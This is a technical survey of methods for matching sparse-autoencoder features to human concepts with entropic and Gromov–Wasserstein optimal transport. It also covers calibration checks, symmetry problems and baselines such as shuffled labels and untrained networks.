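If Cᵢⱼ = ½‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² and ε = σ², each exponential becomes exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε). If each of the n features has weight 1/n, dividing the posteriors by n gives a table with the form of an entropic plan, uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ. Each row sums to 1/n, as required, but column j sums to the average posterior probability of concept j, which can differ from the required bⱼ.

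The two agree if we choose b by maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is (1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ bⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε). Maximising it over weights that sum to 1 gives, for every concept with positive weight,

bⱼ = average over the features of the posterior probability of concept j.

At the fitted weights, the columns therefore also have the right sums. Only one table has this form and these sums, so the table of posteriors is the entropic plan.

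Soft clustering works the same way. *A note on the relations between mixture models* (Vayer and Lasalle, 2025) derives the condition as one step of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard clustering algorithm. EM computes the posteriors, replaces each weight with the average posterior, updates the prototypes, and repeats.

### The deconvolution theorem

Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution*, proved a more general result. In deconvolution, we see points with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and want to recover the distribution of the clean points. For each candidate distribution, we can compute the lowest value of

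average of ½‖x − y‖² + σ² × mutual information

over all plans between the candidate and the observed points. The candidate with the lowest value is also the one with the highest likelihood, provided that the set of candidates is closed under domination. This means that if a distribution is a candidate, so is every distribution that puts mass only where the first one does. With a fixed list of prototypes, the condition holds if we allow every choice of concept weights.

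The proof uses the Gibbs variational principle, which turns the logarithm of a sum into a minimisation. For one feature,

−ε log Σⱼ bⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) = minimum over q of Σⱼ qⱼCᵢⱼ + ε KL(q|b),

where q is any set of shares that sum to 1. The best q is the posterior. Averaged over the features, the left side is ε times the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. The right side becomes the minimum of

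Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + ε KL(P|ab)

over all plans with the right row sums. If c denotes the column sums of P, then KL(P|ab) equals the mutual information of P plus KL(c|b). When we are free to choose b, the best choice is b = c, which makes the last term zero and leaves the entropic transport problem. When b is fixed, the term stays, and Vayer and Lasalle show that the transport value is then only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

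If we remove the penalty and let the prototypes move, the problem becomes k-means clustering, which assigns each point to a single centre. Rigollet and Weed note that k-means does not recover the true centres of a Gaussian mixture even with unlimited data, whereas maximum likelihood can.

Their counterexample shows the problem with fixed weights. Let σ = 1, and let candidate P₁ have half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and candidate P₂ have half at 2 and half at 6. Suppose we observe a single point, at 2. P₂ has a prototype there, so its likelihood is 3.7 times that of P₁. But the plan's only row must send half its mass to each prototype, so the transport cost is 4 for P₂ and 2 for P₁, and transport picks P₁. When P₁ is true, likelihood and transport disagree in this way at least 15% of the time.

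The row is just as misleading, because it splits evenly under P₂ while the posterior probability of the prototype at 2 is 99.97%. Rigollet and Weed show that relaxed transport, which fixes only the weights of the observed points, always agrees with maximum likelihood. Relaxed transport is the same one-sided problem that gave the softmax baseline.

### What imposed weights do to the prior

With imposed weights, each row is still a posterior, but for a different prior. Mena (2026), in *On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport*, calls this prior the tilted weights. We can find it by scaling the column factors vⱼ to sum to 1. For the striped and spotted example at ε = 0.1, if we treat the costs as log-likelihoods for the moment, the three options are:

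| Concept weights | Prior for "striped" | Feature 1, share to "striped" | Feature 2, share to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and imposed (the plan) | 16% | 94% | 6% |
| Equal, as a prior only (the softmax) | 50% | 99% | 25% |
| Fitted by maximum likelihood | 74% | 99.6% | 48% |

The plan's rows are what we would believe if we had first assumed that only 16% of features were about stripes. That figure is the prior needed to make the column totals equal when one feature matches "striped" much better than "spotted" and the other matches "spotted" only slightly better, and nobody chose it. Two features are far too few to estimate weights from, so the fitted row is only an illustration, but feature 2's share changes by a factor of eight.

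Fitting can also remove useful concepts. If "white underparts" has a slightly higher transport cost than "white belly" for every feature, moving weight from "white underparts" to "white belly" raises the likelihood of every feature. "White underparts" then gets a fitted weight of zero, even though it describes the features almost as well.

Imposing weights is reasonable when we know the true ones. Mena, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2020), in *Sinkhorn EM*, proved that the transport objective and the likelihood then have the same minimum with unlimited data. Known weights can even help, as in microscope images of a worm's neurons, where ordinary EM often merged two neighbouring cells and the transport version usually kept them apart. But when the true weights were unknown and far from equal, the transport version found the cluster centres no better than EM or k-means in the paper's simulations.

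### Do network features fit the model?

The model assumes that each feature copies exactly one concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAE latents with first-letter concepts and found that none matched a letter exactly. The SAEs had learned something closer to "the letter near the start" of the word. Other features have more than one meaning. The method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) gave one neuron of a vision transformer two distinct descriptions where earlier methods gave one.

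A feature that responds to both striped breasts and red wings matches both concepts, but a posterior of 50% each would mean that only one matches and we don't know which. A separate yes-or-no probability for each concept would describe the feature better, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. Adding combined concepts to the list would also work in principle, but 312 attributes form 48,516 pairs.

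The model also uses one ε for every feature, as if all were equally noisy. Part of the noise is sampling error, which varies a lot. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, the error bound for IoU is ten times as large for a pair with 100 relevant images as for a pair with 10,000. We could give each feature its own ε, but we would have to estimate thousands of values.

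The costs must also be negative log-likelihoods. Rigollet and Weed extend their theorem to other kinds of noise by using minus the logarithm of the noise density as the cost, with ε = 1. The cost 1 − F1 doesn't correspond to any obvious noise density. The correlation cost 1 − r comes closer, because it is half the squared distance between two vectors with mean 0 and length 1.

With correlation, however, the model also determines ε. For example, with 1,000 images and a feature whose correlation with its concept is 0.5, the squared distance is 1, so the noise variance per image is about 0.001, and ε should be about the same. A lead of just 0.01 in correlation then gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. These odds are far too high, because the model assumes that the noise on each image is independent. Photographs of the same species share poses and backgrounds, so 1,000 of them contain much less information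 than 1,000 independent measurements.

Equal concept weights are hard to defend, since a network need not represent every concept with the same number of features. *Learning to Match via Inverse Optimal Transport* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2018) suggests a deeper problem by comparing films with colleges. Many people can watch the same film, but a student can enter only one college and places are limited. Transport suits college admissions because it accounts for limited supply, but concepts are more like films, since any number of features can represent the same one.

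The probabilistic reading fits marriage markets better than network features. Researchers can count the men and women of each type, so both sets of weights are known. In *Estimating matching affinity matrix under low-rank constraints* (2016), the entropy term stands for differences between people that researchers can't observe, and the entries predict how often each kind of match occurs. A network has only one copy of each feature, so there is no such frequency to predict.

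### Fitting the costs to human matches

Researchers could instead fit the costs and ε to pairs that people have already matched. This is inverse optimal transport, which starts from an observed plan and looks for costs that would produce it.

One plan cannot determine the costs completely. *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport* (Chiu, Wang and Shafto, 2021) shows that a plan determines only the cross-ratios, such as P₁₁P₂₂/(P₁₂P₂₁). Since a plan depends only on C/ε, we also cannot separate the size of the costs from ε using the data. The problem is worse without an entropy penalty because, as Peyré notes, a table of zero costs then makes every plan optimal and so fits any data.

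The costs therefore need a restricted form. For example, we could set ε to 1 and write

Cᵢⱼ = θ₁(1 − F1ᵢⱼ) + θ₂(1 − rᵢⱼ),

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation. The procedure would then be:

1. Ask people to match a sample of features to concepts, and scale the table of matches to sum to 1.
2. Use the row and column sums of this table as the weights.
3. Choose θ₁ and θ₂ to minimise the KL divergence from the human table to the entropic plan.

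The last step is a maximum-likelihood fit. Bao, Li and Sun (2026) show in *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* how to write it as a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. At the solution, the average of each score under the plan equals its average over the human matches. If we fix the costs and fit only ε, we adjust ε until the plan's average cost equals that of the human matches. In the striped and spotted example, if people put 85% of the mass on the main concepts, ε would be 0.16.

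Bao and colleagues warn that a fit to a single observed plan is fragile, and they fit one cost table to several plans at once. For network features, each annotator could supply one of these plans. Li and colleagues' method lets the fitted weights differ from the observed ones, which helps when some matches are wrong or missing.

### Checking calibration on new pairs

Even with a good fit, the shares can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that they agree with how often the matches are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) gives the example that pairs with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6 should be real matches 50 to 60% of the time. To test a plan, people could judge 100 new pairs with shares in that range. If they accept about 55, the shares are calibrated there, and if they accept only 30, the shares are too high. The standard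 error with 100 judgements is about five percentage points, and reaching that precision in each of ten such ranges would take about 1,000 judgements.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual match rates. It can be misleading when the vocabulary is long. If each feature has one right concept out of 312, a table that gives every pair a share of 1/312, about 0.3%, is perfectly calibrated but useless because it ranks all concepts equally. It makes more sense to report the error for large shares separately and to check that right concepts rank above wrong ones.

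Annotators should be able to accept several concepts for one feature. If features have two correct concepts on average, the shares add up to only half the number of true matches, and no choice of ε can calibrate them. A logistic regression that predicts the yes-or-no answers directly from the costs doesn't have this problem. A plan should predict those answers better than the regression does before anyone uses its shares as probabilities.

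No published study appears to have fitted an entropic plan to human matches for a network's features or checked the calibration of the plan's entries. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use inverse transport with neural networks in *Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning Via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling*, but they train the network so that the plan pairs similar inputs. They do not match fixed features to concepts.

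*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) could supply known matches, because some of its SAEs have latents trained to represent chosen concepts. These latents are probably cleaner than ordinary ones, so good calibration on them might not carry over to ordinary latents. For ordinary SAEs, the paper matches each latent to the concept that scores best on training data, then rescores the pair on test data. This guards against pairs that scored well by chance, but the new score measures the quality of a match, not the probability that it is correct.

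The bootstrap described earlier calculates the fraction of resampled datasets in which each concept comes first. These fractions are called probabilities, but they measure how stable the choice is, not how likely it is to be right. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the opacity usually occur together in the dataset, "lung opacity" could come first in all 100 resamples and still be wrong.

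## Can features be aligned with concepts without shared examples?

Most of the costs described so far require inputs that people have labelled and the network has also processed. Such inputs aren't always available. For example, a hospital might release a network's activations but not the scans behind them, while the only data on the concepts come from a survey of how similar people find them. We would then know how the features relate to one another and how the concepts relate to one another, but have no direct link between features and concepts. Gromov–Wasserstein transport, the basis of one baseline in the medical-code experiments, seeks matches using only the relations within each set.

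### Matching by distances

Let Dᵢᵢ′ be the distance between features i and i′, such as 1 minus the correlation of their activations on unlabelled inputs. Let Eⱼⱼ′ be the distance between concepts j and j′, such as an average rating of how different people find them. The problem is to minimise

Σ (Dᵢᵢ′ − Eⱼⱼ′)² Pᵢⱼ Pᵢ′ⱼ′

over all features i and i′ and all concepts j and j′, with the usual row and column sums. If feature i goes to concept j and feature i′ goes to concept j′, this adds little to the total when the two features are about as far apart as the two concepts.

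Suppose features 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, features 1 and 3 are 0.9 apart, and features 2 and 3 are 0.7 apart. Also suppose people place "striped breast" and "striped belly" 0.3 apart, "striped breast" and "red wing" 0.9 apart, and "striped belly" and "red wing" 0.7 apart. With equal weights, matching features 1, 2 and 3 to "striped breast", "striped belly" and "red wing", respectively, has a cost of 0.002. Swapping the first two concepts raises the cost to 0.02, and swapping the first and last instead raises it to 0.09.

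The two sets of distances must be on comparable scales, so researchers often rescale both to run from 0 to 1. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which compares people and multimodal language models, goes further and gives both sets of similarities the same distribution before matching.

### Why the solver can give several answers

In ordinary transport the costs are fixed. Here the cost of a match depends on all the other matches, so the solver has to update the costs as it goes. *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual entropic method, which Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon proposed in 2016:

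1. Choose a starting plan P.
2. Compute the costs Cᵢⱼ = 2 Σᵢ′ⱼ′ (Dᵢᵢ′ − Eⱼⱼ′)² Pᵢ′ⱼ′.
3. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm with these costs and a chosen ε to get a new plan.
4. Return to step 2 until the plan stops changing.

Each plan determines the costs used to compute the next, so a slight early preference can reinforce itself, much as it could in the training on medical codes.

The smallest possible case shows this exactly. Take two features at a distance of 1 and two concepts at a distance of 1, all with equal weights. Both one-to-one matchings fit perfectly. If feature 1 sends a share p of its mass to concept 1, the Gromov–Wasserstein cost is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 at either end and highest in the middle. With m = 2p − 1, each round of the solver replaces m with tanh(m/ε). The possible end points are:

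| ε | Share that feature 1 sends to concept 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 50% |
| 0.9 | 76% or 24% |
| 0.5 | 98% or 2% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% or almost 0% |

At ε = 0.5, a plan that starts with a 51% share on one matching reaches 98% within ten rounds, and one that starts at 49% falls to 2%. A plan that starts at exactly 50% stays there. The data don't favor either matching, so the 98% share reflects only the starting point. A larger ε removes this false confidence but leaves the plan uninformative.

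Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri (2026), in *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods*, note that the entropic problem is generally non-convex unless ε is large, so a solver can settle on a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall. The usual solver can also oscillate without settling. To address this, they move only part of the way from the old plan to the new one in each round. They prove that this approaches a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, but such a point need not be the best plan. The steps used in their proof are small. With distances between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each round moves the plan 1.25% of the way.

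### Concepts that can trade places

Some ambiguity would remain even with a perfect solver. Three equidistant concepts can match three equidistant features in six ways, all with the same cost. If the solver starts from the independent plan, every pair gets the same cost in step 2, so the solver returns the independent plan for any ε. A random start with a small ε can lead to any of the six matchings.

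Four evenly spaced concepts, such as "tiny", "small", "large" and "huge", can be read in either direction because reversing their order leaves the distances between them unchanged. Starting from the independent plan, the solver distinguishes the two ends from the two middle concepts, because the ends are farther from the rest on average, but it cannot distinguish one end from the other. In exact arithmetic, with neighbouring concepts 1 apart and ε = 0.1, the feature for "tiny" ends up with half its mass on "tiny" and half on "huge". This row is the average of two readings that each give the feature one meaning, although it looks like the row of a feature with two opposite meanings. In practice, rounding errors may push the plan into one reading or the other.

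The averaging is visible in the cost here, which is about 1.5 for the averaged plan and 0 for either reading. Researchers should therefore run the solver from many random starts, compare the costs without the entropy term, and keep every plan whose cost is close to the lowest. If those plans disagree, researchers should report them separately, because averaging would hide how the matches depend on one another. For example, if "tiny" is really "huge", then "small" is really "large".

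Bird attributes could have the same problem. "Striped breast", "striped belly", "spotted breast" and "spotted belly" form a grid. If changing the pattern always adds the same distance, and so does changing the body part, swapping "breast" and "belly" throughout leaves every distance unchanged.

### Why more starts may not help

Xu and Kanan (2026) show in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that if some relabelling of one side leaves all its distances unchanged, applying it to any matching leaves the cost unchanged. The proof only renames the terms of the sum that defines the cost. No amount of computation can then identify the right matching from the distances.

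Raising the number of solver starts from 5 to 320 barely changed the average displacement of the matches on a simulated ring of nine evenly spaced colours, from 0.638 to 0.623, where 0 is perfect. With real human judgements of nine such colours, the same increase raised exact recovery from 62% to 100%. People don't perceive these colours as evenly spaced, so the correct matching was identifiable and the solver only needed more attempts.

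One test for symmetry is to find the relabelling that changes the distances between a set's items least, but near-duplicates can make this test misleading. They can trade places with almost no change in distance, which does little harm but made a set of 93 colours score worse than the nine-colour set. Xu and Kanan instead look for the relabelling that changes distances least while moving at least half of the items by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. Under a standard geometric model of colour, the nine colours score 0 and the 93 colours score 0.33. A five-by-five grid also scores 0, and 200 everyday objects score 0.224. A score of 0 proves that there is a symmetry, but a higher score doesn't rule one out, because the search covers only some of the possible relabellings.

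Matching was much more accurate with less regular items. Xu and Kanan took 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models, split the units in each set into two halves, and tried to match the colours as represented by one half to the same colours in the other. With the evenly spaced colours, 75% of the matchings were badly wrong. This fell to 15% with nine colours chosen at random, and to 2% with nine chosen to avoid symmetry. These results suggest that adding irregular concepts to a human vocabulary will help more than extending a regular list.

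These experiments used an exact solver because the entropic one had no usable setting with nine items. When ε was above about 0.001, the plan was completely uniform. Below that, the entries rounded to zero and the program returned a distance of zero, so a rule that keeps the run with the smallest distance would choose an empty plan. Storing logarithms should prevent the rounding problem, and checking the row sums would catch it.

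### Colours and objects

The best-known tests of this approach match people's similarity judgements with other people's or with a model's. Both sets of judgements cover the same items, so researchers can hide the labels during matching and use them afterwards to count correct matches.

In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness rated how different pairs of colours looked. There were 93 colours, and each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and matched one group with another. They ran the entropic solver 200 times with different starts and values of ε, and kept the plan with the lowest cost before the entropy term. These are the averages over 20 random pairs of groups:

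| Groups | Correct colour ranked first | Correct colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of group, most errors were near misses. Matching accuracy for the mixed groups was close to chance, although in one example their distances correlated at 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues stress that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience. The results also apply only to groups. They estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings per person, and they plan such a study.

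An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared the pooled ratings of all 426 people with typical vision to those of two language models. The models received each colour as a written code and rated every pair five times. Two standard formulas for colour distance, LAB and RGB, served as baselines:

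| Compared with people | Correlation of distances | Correct colour ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 matched people better than the groups of people matched each other, probably in part because pooling all 426 people leaves less noise than pooling 128. LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, so a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that individual items can be matched. The study used the models' written ratings, not their activations.

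*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used activations to compare 27 vision models with human judgements of 1,854 everyday objects. The human distances between objects came from 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The best model, a version of CLIP, matched 26.2% of the objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance. Models trained on images without labels or text did no better than chance. The best CLIP models put about half of the objects in the right category, such as animals or tools. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* likewise found that visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials aligned by broad category but not item by item.

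Takahashi and colleagues ran the solver 500 times for each model and reported both the lowest-cost plan and the plan with the most correct matches. For many models trained with labels or text, accuracy was at chance in the lowest-cost plan but about 10% in the other. A researcher who doesn't know the right matches can only choose the lowest-cost plan, so its accuracy is the relevant figure for naming unknown features.

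Features and concepts would be harder to match than any of these sets. There are usually many more features than concepts, and some have no counterpart. Distances between features may also measure something different from distances between concepts. For example, features for knives and forks may often be active together because the objects appear on the same table, while people rate similarity by shape or use. Basing the concept distances on how often labels occur together in another dataset would make the two kinds of distance more comparable.

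### A few known pairs

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested how much a small number of shared examples helps. They trained an SAE for each of several vision models and tried to make latents with the same number represent the same concept. They distinguish two levels of alignment:

- **Instance alignment** means that the same image activates the same latents in both SAEs.
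- **Distributional alignment** means only that the latents have the same overall pattern of activity across all images.

Latents that match on every image also match in distribution, but the converse is false. If two latents are active equally often and independently of everything else, swapping them in one SAE leaves the distribution unchanged but gives the wrong latent for individual images.

They scored the SAEs on translation, which tests whether one model's latents can reconstruct and explain the other's activations, and on concept consistency, which tests whether the same latents carry the same information in both:

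| Training for alignment | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0 |
| Distributions only | 0.14 | 0 |
| Distributions and 1 paired example in 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Distributions and 1 paired example in 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All examples paired | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Matching distributions for translation alone raised the translation score to 0.52, but concept consistency stayed at 0. Pairing 1% of the examples gave scores equal to or higher than those from full pairing, though in a dataset of a million images, 1% is still 10,000 pairs.

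Dhimoila and colleagues avoided Wasserstein losses, which use transport costs to compare distributions, because they take a lot of computation and behave poorly in high dimensions and on small batches. They compared the distributions along one-dimensional projections instead. Their objections are about training on a stream of batches and apply less to computing a single transport plan between fixed lists of features and concepts. They also didn't test Gromov–Wasserstein transport, so their experiments don't show how often it would fail on SAE latents.

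Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials to test whether the alignment scores matched human judgement. In each trial, they saw the images that most activated a latent in one model and chose which of two image sets from another model was more similar. One set came from the corresponding latent and the other from a random one. Volunteers chose the corresponding latent 66.5% of the time when the benchmark rated the alignment as good, 58.6% when it rated it as bad, and 51.7% for SAEs trained without alignment. After adjusting for differences among volunteers and among latents, the odds of a correct choice for well-aligned latents were 1.50 times those for badly aligned ones and 2.75 times those for the unaligned SAEs. The benchmark therefore tracks human judgement, but volunteers still missed about a third of the matches it rated as good.

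Known pairs can help Gromov–Wasserstein transport too, if we add an ordinary transport cost Σ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ that is low for those pairs. In the two-by-two example with ε = 0.5, even a tiny advantage for the right matching moves the solver towards it from the independent plan. Some starts still lead to the wrong matching, but it now has a higher total cost, so comparing the results of many starts can identify the right one. For the four sizes from "tiny" to "huge", one correct pair determines the direction. Three equidistant concepts need two pairs. A ring of nine colours also needs two, because the first pair fixes the rotation and the second rules out the mirror image.

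## How can a real match be told from a chance one?

Among thousands of features, a few will fit almost any label by chance. A transport plan makes this hard to notice because it gives every feature a full row of shares even if the labels are random. Klotz and colleagues matched SAE latents to human labels without transport. They checked their matches by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE and by editing images to see whether the matched latents responded. Both checks are also useful for a transport plan.

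### Building groups of latents

Besides the CUB bird photographs, Klotz and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They ran the images through a vision model, CLIP or DINOv2, and trained SAEs on its output. For each label, a greedy procedure then builds a group of latents one at a time:

1. List the images that have the label. At the start, none of them is covered.
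2. Score every latent against the uncovered images with F0.5, and pick the best one.
3. Add it to the group, which counts as active on an image if at least one of its latents is. If the group's F1 score for the full label doesn't rise, discard the new latent and stop.
4. Mark the images on which the new latent is active as covered. Return to step 2 until the group has three latents.

Step 2 counts only uncovered images, so a latent that covers the same images as an earlier one gets a low score. Suppose 80 images are striped, and a broad latent is active on 100 images, 60 of them striped. Two narrow latents are each active on 35 images, all striped, with no overlap between the two. Each covers 10 of the 20 striped images that the broad latent misses.

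The broad latent has the best F1 score, 0.67 against 0.61. If step 2 used F1, the procedure would start with the broad latent, then add both narrow ones and end with a group score of 0.80. With F0.5, it adds the two narrow latents first, for a group score of 0.93, then rejects the broad one because adding it would lower the score to 0.80.

The overall match score is the average F1 of the groups. Klotz and colleagues found that this score rose steadily for untrained SAEs as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and with both vision models. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched in the same way, from a trained SAE's score.

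Part of that rise is due to chance. If activations and labels were unrelated, a correlation across 1,000 independent images would have a standard error of about 0.03. The best of 128 such correlations would average about 0.08, and the best of 4,096 about 0.11. But an untrained SAE's latents can also have real correlations with labels, because its random weights act on the output of a trained vision model, which already separates images by color and shape.

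### Testing matches on edited images

Each edited bird image replaces one attribute with another. For COCO, Klotz and colleagues removed one kind of object from each scene and kept 2,534 pairs after people checked each pair.

For each pair, the group matched to the added attribute scores +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The group matched to the removed attribute is scored the same way. The intervention score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Suppose the groups for added attributes switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for removed attributes switch off in 30% and on in 5%. The score is then 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where nothing is added.

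One COCO latent was the best match for "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all about tennis, but one of them had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a picture can help tell whether the latent responds to balls or to tennis courts, which is hard to do with labels alone.

### What the edits revealed

Klotz and colleagues first checked whether their scores could distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. Both the match score and the intervention score could, and the intervention score fell almost to zero without training. Three existing measures did worse. One barely changed, one failed only on the birds, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

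Groups of latents consistently matched labels better than single latents. Choosing the group greedily was essential. Taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores instead gave an adjusted match score of 0.16 for one SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, compared with 0.40 for the greedy procedure. All the SAEs still scored well below a linear classifier trained on the vision model's output, so small groups of latents left out much of the information about the labels.

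The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on each image, and BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. With CLIP, the results were:

| SAE type | Match score, birds | Intervention score, birds | Intervention score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in large dictionaries |
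| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows the match score | Falls in large dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match score | Best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

Across SAE types and sizes, higher match scores tended to go with higher intervention scores on the birds. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents, because match scores kept rising or levelled off in large dictionaries while most intervention scores fell. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only four SAE types and six sizes. The decline was milder with DINOv2, which suggests that large dictionaries don't always cause it.

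The edits also switched groups of latents on or off that were matched to attributes the edits should not have affected, in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low. Flips in random directions cancel out in an average, but a single latent's response to a single edit is weak evidence of a real match.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE with purely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used harder baselines, fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest. They tested these on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of at least 73,728 latents.

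One baseline kept the latents' decoder vectors close to their random starting values. A language model could describe these latents almost as well as fully trained ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. The baseline also matched or beat the trained SAE at editing facts in the model's output. However, the constraint allowed a cosine similarity to the starting values as low as 0.8, so up to 36% of a vector's squared length could come from training.

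Freezing the decoder completely had a larger effect. The editing score fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6, and reconstruction was also much worse. But when the researchers used the single best latent to detect a concept such as sentiment or programming language, the SAE with a random decoder was as accurate as the trained one, at 0.70. With a random encoder, which determines when each latent is active, accuracy was 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. The same can happen in a cost table, because a concept's lowest-cost feature is also the best of thousands.

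They also trained four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

Matches can also be compared with those from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models. Features of an untrained network can still follow patterns in its input, such as which words occur.

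Results without such baselines are harder to interpret. Fereidouni and colleagues found that their separation score for news topics rose from 0.65 to 0.71 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 latents to 65,000. The score is automatically 1 if a latent is active for only one topic. With four equally common topics, a latent that is active at random on just two articles has a one in four chance of scoring 1. Larger dictionaries tend to have more latents that are rarely active, so part of the increase could be an artefact. Scoring untrained SAEs of both sizes would show how much.

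### Four tests for a transport plan

#### Shuffle the labels

The first test estimates what the plan would look like if the features and labels were unrelated:

1. Shuffle the images in the label table, keeping each image's labels together. This preserves how common each label is and how often labels occur together, but breaks their link to the activations.
2. Recompute the costs and the plan with the same weights and ε.
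3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and compare each entry of the real plan with the same entry in the shuffled plans.

If photographs of the same species share labels and backgrounds, shuffling the photographs individually makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Keeping each species' photographs together during the shuffle is safer.

In the striped and spotted example, suppose there are 200 images, no image has both labels, and the two features are active together on 50 images. Shuffling then gives a swap cost D that averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The table shows the range of shares that feature 1 sends to "striped" in 95% of shuffles:

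| ε | Range in shuffled plans | Share in the real plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45–55% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 27–73% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 12–88% | 99.6% |

The real share is outside the chance range at every ε, but no fixed cutoff for shares can work at both ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.5. A share of 85% would be well within the chance range at ε = 0.05, while a share of 60% would be strong evidence of a real match at ε = 0.5.

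With 4,096 latents and 312 attributes, the transport plan has nearly 1.3 million entries, and about 64,000 would pass a 5% test by chance. Correcting for this by testing each entry separately would require tens of millions of shuffles. A faster method is to express each entry as a number of standard deviations above its own shuffled average and record the largest value in each shuffled plan. If we accept only entries in the real plan that exceed 95% of these maxima, the chance of even one false match is about 5%.

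The weights can cause a noise feature to pass the test. Suppose feature 2 were a noise feature active on 40 striped and 40 spotted images, exactly as chance predicts. Feature 1 takes up most of the weight of "striped", so the noise feature would send 90% of its mass to "spotted" at ε = 0.1. That share is far outside the range in the shuffled plans, because shuffling also destroys feature 1's real match, so the noise feature would pass.

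To avoid this, we can shuffle only one feature's activations at a time. In a typical shuffle, the noise feature still sends about 90% of its mass to "spotted", so its original share is no longer surprising. For the original feature 2, which is active on 50 spotted and 40 striped images, about 6% of such shuffles give at least as strong a preference for "spotted". This agrees with the earlier resampling result that its preference is uncertain. Shuffling thousands of features separately takes a lot of computation, but a researcher can limit it to the matches that pass the first test.

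#### Use an untrained network

Shuffling can't show whether a real match depends on learning. To test that, we need to repeat the whole procedure with an untrained SAE on the trained network, and again with an SAE trained on a network with random weights. The first comparison shows what SAE training contributed to the match, and the second shows what network training contributed.

Latent 57 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 57 in another, so we can't compare their transport plans entry by entry. Instead, we can compare the distributions of matched-pair costs. For example, we could count the trained latents with a lower matched cost than 99% of the untrained ones. The dictionaries should have the same size and similar activation frequencies, since both affect F1.

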